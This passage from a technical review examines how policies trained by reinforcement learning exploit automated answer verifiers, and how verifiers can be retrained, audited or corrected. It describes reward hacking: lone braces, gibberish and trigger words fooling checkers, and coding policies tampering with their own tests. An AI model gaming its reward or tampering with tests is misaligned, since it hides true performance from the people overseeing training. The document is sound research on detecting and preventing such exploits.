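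Cooper's updates could still lower the brace's score indirectly, because all scores depend on the same weights. Master-RM generalised in this way, but the truncated openers it was trained on resemble empty responses far more than Cooper's full-length rewrites do.

Cooper's verifier also gets the least training on the hardest problems, where exploits do the most damage. If the policy never solves a problem, Math-Verify accepts none of its rollouts, except by rare error, so Cooper has no pair to train on and skips the problem. The same often happens when the policy rarely solves a problem. Verifier training would stop altogether if the policy collapsed completely into an exploit that Math-Verify rejects.

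The verifier may also learn a shortcut from the pairs. The policy writes every positive, and the assistant writes every negative with deliberately bad reasoning, so the verifier could separate them by recognising bad reasoning, without comparing the final answer to the reference.

Cooper therefore leaves open whether training on the policy's own false positives would work better, and whether the verifier needs continuous updates at all. Hong and colleagues could have generated similar pairs before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned VerifyRM on them once and then frozen it. If the policy hadn't fooled that verifier either, the new data would explain the result, not the updates during training. The only frozen verifier they compare against is the original VerifyRM, and they don't show the responses that fooled it.

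### Results on two small models

Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 10,000 problems sampled from the DeepMath dataset. A copy of the same small model served as the assistant, so that the rewrites would not bring in knowledge from a stronger one. Training lasted ten passes through the data, or about 195 steps at 512 problems per batch. The frozen verifier collapsed near step 120, after about six passes.

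The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, average | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.63 | 54.57 (printed as 54.93) | 29.58 | 38.50 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.55 | 57.48 | 34.20 | 42.19 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.70 | 29.17 (printed as 38.91) | 20.70 | 24.80 |
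| Cooper | 58.05 | 58.02 | 34.88 | 42.69 |

Two of the Qwen averages in the August 2025 version of the paper don't match the scores beside them. The larger discrepancy is in the row for the frozen verifier, where the printed average is 38.91 but the five scores average 29.17. The paper reports a 16% drop from the untrained model's score, but the recalculated averages give a drop of 25.4 percentage points, nearly half of that score. The averages for Cooper and for Math-Verify alone are correct, so the errors don't affect the comparison between them.

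Cooper beat the frozen verifier by a wide margin on both models, which is good evidence that something in the second stage prevented a collapse. Its advantage over Math-Verify alone is only 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. The evaluation sampled eight answers per problem, so sampling alone could give each Qwen score on MATH-500 a standard error of up to 0.8 points. The averages are less noisy, and Cooper was ahead on four of the five benchmarks for each model. However, the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

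Part of the small gain may also come from the fractional rewards. When Hong and colleagues rounded Cooper's rewards to 0 or 1, the Qwen average fell to 57.86. An engineer would lose little by using the rule-based checker alone on a dataset like this one. Cooper would be more useful on problems whose answers Math-Verify often fails to parse, but Hong and colleagues didn't test those separately.

### Stable accuracy on VerifyBench

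Hong and colleagues also tested the verifier on VerifyBench as it changed during training. Its accuracy stayed around 89.7%, fluctuating by less than half a point. The pairwise loss could have let the scores drift upwards or taught the verifier a shortcut that fails on ordinary responses, but the stable accuracy suggests that neither happened to any great extent.

But stable accuracy doesn't show that the verifier became harder to exploit. The policy exploited the frozen verifier, whose accuracy would have been at least as stable because its weights never changed. VerifyBench is a fixed set of responses that doesn't include whatever the policy learns to write during training, so a verifier could start accepting every lone brace without losing any accuracy on VerifyBench. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns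 that accuracy on labelled responses may not match a reward model's performance in reinforcement learning.

A better test would take the rollouts that the frozen verifier wrongly rewarded and score them with successive versions of Cooper's verifier, to find out whether the updates removed that exploit, and when. Hong and colleagues don't report this test, but they do report that Cooper's training reward stayed around 0.5 while accuracy on MATH-500 rose. An exploit therefore probably didn't take over training as it did with the frozen verifier, but one that appeared in a few percent of rollouts could have gone unnoticed.

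### Designs that train on live rollouts

Other designs train a verifier on both the correct and the wrong rollouts from the policy. One is PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a policy and a verifier that writes out its reasoning. Moonshot AI used a related method for its Kimi K2 model. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen, but they freeze the judge before training an agent against it.

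| Design | Source of the labels | Update of the learned verifier | Comparison with a frozen verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Math-Verify selects correct rollouts; an assistant writes wrong ones | Pairwise loss at every step | The frozen verifier failed near step 120 |
| PRIME | Exact match with the reference; test cases for code | Cross-entropy on the current batch at every step | Cui and colleagues call online updating key to the method's success |
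| RL Tango | Exact match with the reference | Reinforcement learning, one step for every three policy steps | On a toy task, a frozen verifier did worse than no verifier |
| Kimi K2 | Outcomes of tasks that a program can check | Refinement on the policy's rollouts during training | None reported |
| VeriCUA | Programs that inspect the finished task | Reinforcement learning on rollouts from four fixed agents | None; the judge is frozen during agent training |

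PRIME's learned model starts as a copy of the policy and gives a reward for each token $y_t$:

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the learned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the scale. A token's reward is positive if the learned model assigns it a higher probability than the starting policy does. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole response, and the learned model is trained with a cross-entropy loss so that this score predicts whether the final answer is correct. One label per response is therefore enough to produce a reward for every token. The policy receives these rewards in addition to the one for its final answer.

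PRIME samples 1,024 rollouts at each step, and the rule-based check that supplies the reward also supplies the labels. After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.0% on seven math and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on outcome rewards alone. On MATH-500, the two policies scored 78.2% and 73.2%, respectively.

These results don't show that PRIME can repair an answer verifier. Cui and colleagues treat exact matching as unhackable. If exact matching accepted a wrong answer, the policy would earn the outcome reward, and the learned model would train on that answer as correct. Token rewards can also create weaknesses. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), summing imperfect rewards over later steps amplifies their errors and lets a policy exploit steps with spuriously high rewards.

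In *RL Tango*, the verifier gets the question and the policy's solution but not the reference answer. It writes a verdict on each step and then one on the whole solution. It receives a reward when its overall verdict agrees with the rule-based check and a smaller one for following the required format, so nobody has to label the individual steps.

The verifier initially learned to label every solution incorrect, because most of the early solutions were. The researchers fixed this by weighting each solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or incorrect. If 10% of solutions are correct, each correct solution counts three times as much as an incorrect one, and the correct solutions make up 25% of the total weight.

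After 200 policy steps, the average score on five competition-level mathematics benchmarks was 46.1% with the verifier and 37.0% with GRPO alone. This comparison doesn't account for the extra computation needed to run and train the verifier. In the GRPO runs, the weight on the step verdicts decayed from 0.1 to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of exploits. A policy that found a weakness in the verifier late in training would therefore have gained almost nothing from it, which makes the experiment a weak test of robustness.

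*RL Tango* tests a frozen verifier on a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. The policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished below plain GRPO. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate feedback, not to an exploit. When they instead froze the policy and kept training the verifier, the verifier soon stopped improving. This is some evidence for collecting fresh rollouts, since a changing policy gives the verifier new kinds of responses to learn from.

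Kimi, Moonshot's model brand, says that Kimi K2 acts as its own critic on tasks whose results no program can check, such as writing a research report, and judges answers against rubrics. According to Nain's summary of the technical report in *Kimi K2*, the critic starts with supervised fine-tuning on preference data and compares responses in pairs. During reinforcement learning, it continues to train on rollouts from tasks whose outcomes a program can verify.

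A similar division might work within mathematics. When the reference is an integer and the answer is clearly marked, a rule-based checker should rarely reject a correct answer, so its rejections would make good labels. An engineer could update the verifier model at every step on these problems and use it to grade problems whose answers are formulas or sets. Training on the integer problems would teach the verifier to reject lone braces, but not to catch exploits that only work on formulas. There seems to be no published test of this arrangement.

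### A judge trained online and then frozen

VeriCUA's judge decides which conditions of a task to check and when it has enough evidence for a verdict. A second, frozen model inspects the computer for it. The judge receives a reward of +1 for a correct verdict without inspection and +0.7 for one after inspection. A wrong verdict receives −0.7 without inspection and −0.3 with it, and failing to reach a verdict receives −1. If inspection always led to the right verdict, it would give a higher expected reward whenever the judge had less than about an 82% chance of being right without it.

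This training raised the judge's agreement with the true outcomes on a set of desktop tasks from 73.7% to 82.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's verification transcripts added 5.7 points and reinforcement learning added 2.6. Wang and colleagues then froze the judge and trained an agent against it. The agent solved 132 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 123 before training. When an untrained version of the judge supplied the reward, the agent solved 128.

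The frozen judge agreed with the true outcomes 81.4% of the time during the agent's training, compared with 77.8% for the untrained version. Its lead shrank only slightly, from 4.2 points in the first half to 3.2 in the second. Wang and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 4.6% but no false-positive rate. Since 18.6% of verdicts disagreed with the true outcome and few were unresolved, the judge must have accepted a failed attempt in more than 13% of all verdicts. A longer run might have given the agent time to exploit some of those errors.

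### Every step or in rounds

None of these experiments compares updating the verifier at every step with updating it in rounds on the same labels, so the choice depends mostly on practical differences, especially the cost of each label.

A full batch in Cooper can supply 512 pairs, or about 100,000 over the run, and PRIME labels about 1,000 rollouts per step. Only an automatic labeller can label at these rates. An audit of 200 accepted rollouts every 100 steps provides an average of two labels per step, and at an exploit share of 1.5% it finds one false positive about every 33 steps. A verifier updated on each day's audit labels would train almost entirely on answers it had already judged correctly. When labels are expensive, the engineer has to save them up and train in rounds.

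PRIME and *RL Tango* avoid this problem because they rely on a rule-based check for every rollout. But if that check is reliable, it can serve as the answer verifier, and the learned model is only needed for more detailed feedback. Engineers need the retraining loop when no such check is available. Cooper comes closer to that situation because it uses Math-Verify mainly to identify some of the correct answers, but as a result it has to use invented negatives.

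Cooper generates 8,192 rollouts per full batch, so 512 rewrites add about 6% more generations, before any retries. It also trains a verifier about as large as the policy, and Hong and colleagues list this overhead as a limitation. Training in rounds updates the verifier less often, but each round needs its own tests and may leave the policy's hardware idle.

Small, frequent updates avoid a sudden change in the reward, and they can correct an exploit while it is still rare if the labels include examples of it. However, a bad update also takes effect immediately. If the verifier in *RL Tango* had been supplying the whole reward when it began to reject everything, the policy would have stopped learning. In a round-based loop, a test on known correct answers would have detected this failure before the verifier graded any rollouts.

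Cooper and PRIME train the verifier only on the current batch, so it could forget earlier repairs, and the policy and verifier could cycle between old exploits. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a safer rule for a related problem, where a reward model learns to tell expert demonstrations from an agent's behaviour. Each update uses the behaviour of all past versions of the agent, not just the latest one. A verifier for mathematics could similarly add examples from a replay set to every batch.

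Continuous updates are harder to audit, because almost every batch has a different verifier. Saving all 195 versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision would take nearly 600 gigabytes. The reward curve is also harder to interpret, because a lasting rise in reward on the same problems could mean that the verifier has become more lenient. With a fixed verifier, such a rise comes from a change in the policy, whether real progress or an exploit.

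An engineer can separate these causes with two extra measurements. Scoring a fixed set of old rollouts with the current verifier shows how the verifier has changed, and scoring current rollouts with an old verifier shows how the policy has changed. The engineer can also train a copy of the verifier at every step but use it to supply rewards only after it passes the tests. This delays corrections, but it gives someone a chance to catch a faulty update before it affects the policy.

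## When to update, and what to do with the policy afterwards

Repairing a verifier takes labels, tests and sometimes a pause in training, so an engineer has to decide which exploits are urgent. The most useful evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who introduced known errors into an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker and tracked how each one affected the policy.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

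Each problem in the experiments is a chain of three to six decimal numbers to add or subtract, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, were trained with DAPO for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. Both solved roughly 20% of the problems at the start and about 90% after training with the perfect checker.

For 500 new problems, the table gives the accuracy of a single attempt, then the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

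| Planted error | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, any of 16 | OLMo, one attempt | OLMo, any of 16 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% | 75.8% | |
| None | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% | Delay |
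| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 70.4% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% | Collapse |

A delay means that the true reward lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it. Systematic false negatives caused a delay because the policy learned to avoid the kinds of answers the checker rejected. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

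In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stalls. With the 10% tolerance, the checker was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a reward of 1, so GRPO-style training had few differences in reward to learn from. A collapse is worse because the true reward falls. These patterns held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model behaved similarly in a shorter run.

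Halving the tolerance, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it, lowered the initial false-positive rate but produced less accurate policies. The one-sided error probably trained them to overestimate or underestimate. A patch that removes half of a checker's false positives can therefore make the final policy less accurate.

The other result concerns the relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$ that caused the off-by-one error described earlier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model plateaued at a planted tolerance of $10^{-4}$ and collapsed at larger ones. Near misses seem hard to exploit on most mathematics problems, but a policy can evidently learn to produce them in decimal arithmetic, so patching the tolerance is more urgent for a dataset with many decimal problems.

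### Which exploits take over

The checker rewarded the single words "Certainly" and "python" equally. Policies that opened with "Certainly" then mostly reasoned correctly, but those that used "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

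Here $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage rollout $y_i$ would get from a perfect checker. Suppose one rollout in a group of four is correct. Its advantage is +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. If the trigger appears in two of the wrong rollouts, $C$ is −0.58. If it appears in the correct rollout and one wrong one, $C$ is +0.58. $C$ measures whether a behaviour tends to accompany correct answers, regardless of how much reward the faulty checker gives it.

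The researchers then used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate OLMo run for each. They published four examples in detail:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

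Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually died out. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with correct solutions.

The ranking rule from Gupta and Joshi multiplies frequency by conditional advantage, but in these four examples the final reward doesn't follow the product, so it seems safer to consider the two separately. An engineer can estimate both from audited rollouts, as long as the audit includes some that the verifier rejected.

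However, a low starting frequency is only weak evidence that a false positive will stay rare. "Rare" here means about 5% of responses, and these runs lasted at most 300 steps on problems the policy could learn to solve. In the experiments by Huang's group, lone braces and gibberish fooled the fine-tuned verifier. These responses were always wrong and presumably started out much rarer than 5%, but they still took over around step 450.

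### A trusted check on some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect checker on some training steps, without changing the faulty one used on the rest. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. With the "python" trigger, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two.

In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker therefore accepted every answer, so its steps provided almost no training signal and the policy learned almost entirely from the trusted steps. As a result, a repaired verifier may receive many correct answers that still contain the old trigger, and it should accept them.

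Over 500 steps of 256 rollouts each, training requires 12,800 trusted verdicts if one step in ten is trusted, and 64,000 if one in two is. Only an automatic checker could supply that many verdicts.

The experiment suggests that an incomplete repair can be enough. If the perfect checker runs on every second step, a wrong answer containing "python" earns a reward half the time on average. This fits the earlier finding that the policy doesn't exploit a trigger that works only half the time. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Honest attempts earned a growing reward in these runs, but on problems the policy can't solve, an occasional false positive may be the only thing it learns from.

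### How long there is to act

The time available depends on how fast the exploit spreads and how fast an audit can collect examples of it. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

Suppose the exploit share starts at 0.1%, and its log-odds grow by 0.1 at every training step. After $t$ steps it is

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{1 + 999\,e^{-0.1t}}$$

and it reaches half of accepted rollouts after about 69 steps. If the engineer audits 20 random accepted rollouts per step, the expected number of false positives found by step $t$ is

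$$20\int_0^t q(s)\,ds = 200\,\ln\!\left(\frac{999 + e^{0.1t}}{1000}\right)$$

This passes 1 at about step 18, when the exploit share is 0.6%, but doesn't reach 50 until about step 57, when the share is about 22%. The table also shows what happens if the exploit spreads twice as fast, or if the engineer audits ten times as many rollouts after the first hit.

| Growth in log-odds per step | Audits per step | First false positive expected | 50 expected | Exploit share by then |
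|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | Step 18 | Step 57 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 20, then 200 after the first hit | Step 18 | Step 34 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 20 | Step 12 | Step 32 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 20, then 200 after the first hit | Step 12 | Step 21 | 6% |

An engineer can patch a rule after one false positive by tracing it to a line of code and generating similar cases. Retraining a verifier model usually takes more examples, and auditing at the original rate finds most of them too late, so the first false positive should trigger much heavier auditing. In the slower case, this raises the total from about 1,100 labels to about 3,600, which is probably worth it to act at 3% rather than 22%.

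Searching stored rollouts can save some of that work. If the verifier accepts 1,000 rollouts per step, the training logs should already contain about 50 copies of the exploit when the audit finds the first one. A text search will find most of the copies if the exploit is a stock phrase or a single brace, but an exploit with varied text would need the extra audits.

Real exploits don't grow at a constant rate, because the gradients in the growth condition given earlier change as the policy learns. They also start at unpredictable times. In a study of rubric-based rewards that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases planted in a judge after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Starting an update when an audit finds an exploit therefore makes more sense than scheduling one every few hundred steps.

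### Continue, go back or start again

Once the new verifier is ready, the engineer can keep training the current policy, return to an earlier checkpoint or restart from the base model. The last option has precedents in iterated preference training, but the considerations below are mostly inferences from how GRPO works.

Continuing to train the same policy keeps everything it has learned, including the exploit. This works if the policy still solves enough problems for the new verifier to reward. In the first table above, the Qwen policy that collapsed under the "python" trigger was right 0.6% of the time. A batch of 256 rollouts would contain one or two correct answers, compared with about 53 from the untrained model. Even with 16 attempts per problem, only 4% of problems would yield a correct answer, compared with 86% before training. Starting again from the base model would produce far more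 correct answers for the new verifier to reward.

Continuing to train the same policy looks more attractive after a plateau. The "Certainly" policy solved 64% of problems in one attempt and 90% in at least one of 16, so most groups would contain correct answers to reinforce. But a policy that has plateaued may also have stopped trying approaches that used to work occasionally. The OLMo policy trained with the 10% tolerance tripled its single-attempt accuracy, yet the share of problems it could solve in 16 attempts fell from 75.8% to 70.4%. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint might recover some of the lost solutions.

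The usual compromise is to return to an earlier checkpoint. In the timing example, an engineer who swaps verifiers at step 57 could return to step 30, when the exploit share was about 2%, and lose only 27 steps. To choose a checkpoint, the engineer can sample rollouts from several saved ones, score them with the new verifier, and audit some of the results. The old training reward can't be used for this because the exploit inflated it. The chosen checkpoint will still produce the exploit occasionally, so resuming with a verifier that accepts the exploit would probably lead to the same failure.

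Whichever policy the engineer chooses, the system may still hold rollouts scored by the old verifier, because many training systems generate rollouts ahead of time or use each batch for several updates. If these rollouts keep their old rewards, they will continue to reinforce the exploit after the new verifier is in place. The engineer should rescore each stored group of rollouts and recalculate its advantages. After a return to an earlier checkpoint, it is simpler to discard rollouts from the later policy, because the restored policy might be very unlikely to generate them. The reference model in a KL penalty may also have learned the exploit if the system updated it during the run, and the penalty would then pull the policy back towards the exploit.

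The training reward will also drop suddenly, and the size of the drop can show whether the new verifier is rejecting correct answers. Suppose the old verifier accepted 60% of rollouts and the audit found that 22% of those were exploits. A new verifier that removed every false positive and kept every correct answer would accept 47% of the same rollouts. If it accepts only 40%, it is rejecting about one in seven of the correct answers that the old verifier accepted. GRPO can handle the drop itself because it compares each rollout only with others in its group. An algorithm such as PPO trains a second model to predict rewards, and those predictions would at first be too high, so the algorithm would penalize rollouts that don't deserve it.

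### When correct answers are hard to find

Removing an exploit doesn't give the policy another way to earn rewards. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a coding task where the policy could tamper with the tests that graded it. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems. For roughly the first ten steps, both models often tried to tamper with the tests but mostly failed. They then tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they began tampering again, this time successfully, and tampering soon dominated training. This happened in all five random seeds for each model.

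Phi-4-mini kept solving problems when given a mixture of easy and medium ones, and it never went back to tampering. Llama solved fewer of them and went back to tampering. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and tampering returned sooner in both models when the limit was lower.

Nobody repaired the tests in these experiments, and the first attempts failed by themselves, so the results don't directly show what happens after a verifier update. They suggest adding easier problems when training resumes, especially if the policy solves few of the current ones. They also suggest that a period without exploits after an update is poor evidence that the update worked, because the policy may not have found the next exploit yet.

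### Leaving the verifier as it is

Updating may be unnecessary if training tolerates the verifier's errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted every test result for randomly chosen groups of rollouts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean run. At 30%, it was about two points below the clean run. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

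The tolerance has a simple explanation. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage $A$ in it, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With 20% of groups inverted, the policy still gets 60% of the clean signal, in the right direction. But this is an unusually mild kind of error. If the policy can't solve a problem and all eight programs in a group fail every test, inversion gives them all the same higher reward, so the policy still learns nothing from that group. A verifier that accepts a lone brace, by contrast, can single out one wrong program for reinforcement. Inverting 10% of individual rollouts instead of whole groups gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for groups and 0.900 for clean training. The researchers also drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had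 no permanent weakness to learn.

Plesner and colleagues' tests with real judges are closer to the retraining loop's problem. With a 30-billion-parameter judge that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the rewards from the judge kept rising. That looks like exploitation, although they did only one run per judge and didn't identify an exploit.

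*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, published in September 2026 by some of the same researchers, tests real judges on health, legal and finance tasks. Policies trained against one judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average one point below those trained against the best judge in each setting. Its estimated cost was about 1% of that of the frontier judges used for evaluation. On the hard health tasks, Gemma agreed with the frontier judges at an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.76. Qwen3 8B had about the same F1 score, but a policy trained against it finished below the untrained model. The study doesn't establish which judge errors caused this difference, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular exploit is safe to ignore.

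Another alternative is to correct the policy's updates for known error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces the verifier's reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14, so correct answers average exactly 1 and wrong answers exactly 0. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, so correct answers average zero and wrong ones are discouraged. Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's usual normalisation, which would cancel them.

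In mathematics experiments with artificial verifier errors, the backward and forward corrections both recovered most of the lost accuracy. In one test, where false negatives depended on the format of the answer, Cai and colleagues raised the average over six benchmarks from 17.6% without correction to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. With a real rule-based checker, they estimated the false-negative rate by sending a sample of rejected answers to a small verifier model. The forward correction then added 1.4 to 2.4 points, depending on the policy.

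*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a related correction that is exactly unbiased for Dr. GRPO and approximate for ordinary GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics when a reward model's error rates were estimated from labelled examples. An audit of both accepted and rejected rollouts could supply such estimates.

| Work | Domain | Errors covered | Main gap for the retraining loop |
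|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Code, with a small science test | Random errors, drawn afresh each time; two model judges | No controlled test of persistent weaknesses |
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Health, law and finance | Natural errors of real judges, not separated by type | No mathematics, and no account of which errors do harm |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics | Random errors, format-dependent false negatives, and a real checker's false negatives | No exploitable false positives |
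| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Mathematics and other tasks | Random errors, and real reward models with estimated error rates | No exploitable false positives |

Neither correction removes the incentive to use an exploit. If the verifier always accepts a lone brace, the backward correction gives the brace 1.29 every time, while a correct answer averages 1. The forward correction gives the brace +0.2, while a correct answer averages zero. Correcting for average error rates is therefore a reasonable substitute for retraining when an audit finds scattered mistakes with no common feature, but a recurring exploit like the brace requires a new verifier.

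## Conditions under which the loop converges

There seems to be no proof that the retraining loop converges. The closest results come from online learning, repeated retraining and adversarial training. Each relies on assumptions that the loop only partly meets.

### Three meanings of convergence

Convergence could mean that the verifier stops changing, that the exploit share falls to zero, or that true reward stops rising.

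A verifier that has stopped changing may still accept wrong answers. In the sphere problem, an approximate answer is right only if the question asks for one. Suppose 70% of such questions ask for an approximation, the policy always approximates, and the checker compares the answer with the reference without reading the question. Accepting the approximate answers is wrong on 30% of the questions and rejecting them is wrong on 70%, so the engineer keeps the rule that accepts them. Every rollout on these problems then gets a reward of 1, so the policy keeps approximating. The next audit finds the same errors and leads to the same rule, so the loop has converged with an exploit share of 30% on these problems.

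A faulty or unlucky audit can also stop the loop early. If the labeller accepts the same exploit as the verifier, retraining never removes it. If exploits make up 0.5% of accepted rollouts, more than a third of 200-rollout audits will find no false positives.

True reward can level off while exploits remain, as in the plateaus Egashira's group observed. It can also keep rising long after the last exploit is gone, because the policy is still learning mathematics. Engineers care most about the exploit share, but the theorems on retraining and adversarial training mostly concern whether the models stop changing.

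### A patching game

The following game is a hypothetical illustration. The policy can solve problems honestly, and the verifier then accepts its answers with probability $s$. It can also use one of $K$ exploits, each of which earns a reward of 1 unless the verifier blocks it. In each round, the policy switches to whichever option has the highest expected reward, and the engineer then blocks any exploit it used.

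Suppose the verifier can block only one exploit at a time, so each new patch undoes the previous one. The table compares this verifier with one that keeps every patch, for three exploits, A, B and C.

| Round | One block at a time: policy uses | Blocked afterwards | Every block kept: policy uses | Blocked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A, B |
| 3 | C | C | C | A, B, C |
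| 4 | A | A | Honest solving | A, B, C |

If the verifier blocks only one exploit at a time, the policy always has another that works, so its training reward is 1 and its true reward is 0 in every round. If the verifier keeps every block, the policy runs out of exploits after at most $K$ rounds.

A verifier that can block only one exploit does better by choosing it at random for each rollout. Every exploit then pays $1 - 1/K$ on average, and honest solving wins only if

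$$s \ge 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

with a tie when the two sides are equal. No other way of choosing the block does better, because the $K$ blocking probabilities add up to 1 and the smallest of them can't exceed $1/K$. A policy that solves 60% of its problems would stay honest against two exploits, which pay 50% each, but not against three, which pay 67%. If the verifier could block $m$ exploits at once, the threshold would be $1 - m/K$. With ten exploits, the same policy would stay honest if the verifier blocked four at a time. On a problem it solves only 5% of the time, the verifier would have to block all ten.

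In experiments by Egashira's group, policies did not switch to the trigger that worked half the time, although honest solving earned a reward only about 20% of the time at the start. Under the game's assumptions, they would have switched. Real policies change more slowly than the game assumes, which probably explains the difference.

Keeping every patch can make the verifier reject more correct answers, an effect the game does not model. If each of 20 patches rejects 1% of the remaining correct answers, the acceptance rate for honest solving falls from 60% to 49%.

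The number of exploits also depends on how much each patch covers. A verifier that learns to reject gibberish in general deals with all of it in one round, whereas one that blocks gibberish strings one at a time will never finish, because there are practically endless strings.

### How many mistakes a verifier can make

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, gives a bound for learners that generalise in this way. Suppose that the correct way to judge answers is one of a finite list $C$ of candidate rules. The halving algorithm keeps every candidate that agrees with all the labels so far and judges each new answer by majority vote. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the algorithm deletes them. It never deletes the correct rule, so the number of mistakes $M$ satisfies

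$$M \le \log_2 |C|$$

The algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes with 1,024 candidate rules and at most 19 with a million. The patching game with full memory is a special case. Each of the $K$ exploits may or may not need blocking, so there are $2^K$ candidate rules and the algorithm makes at most $K$ mistakes.

The verifier stays fixed during a round, and the policy may repeat one mistake thousands of times. One labelled copy of the mistake is enough to eliminate half of the candidates, so the bound applies to the number of rounds in which the audit finds a mistake.

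The bound depends on the majority vote. A learner that instead picks any one rule consistent with the labels might eliminate only that rule after each mistake, so with 1,024 candidates it could make 1,023 mistakes. Fine-tuning looks more like this, since it produces one set of weights that fits the data, without a vote. A neural network also has far more candidates. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has $2^{24{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so even with a majority vote the bound allows 24 billion mistakes. The bound is informative only when the engineer is choosing among a modest number of rules, as with a rule-based checker.

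The list of candidate rules must also include the correct one. If a checker ignores the question, none of its candidate rules can be right about every sphere problem, so the halving algorithm would eventually delete them all.

Wrong labels are just as damaging, because a single one can cause the correct rule to be deleted. If 1% of labels are wrong, an audit of 200 rollouts has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Later algorithms reduce a candidate rule's weight after a mistake instead of deleting the rule. They tolerate some wrong labels, but are guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best candidate.

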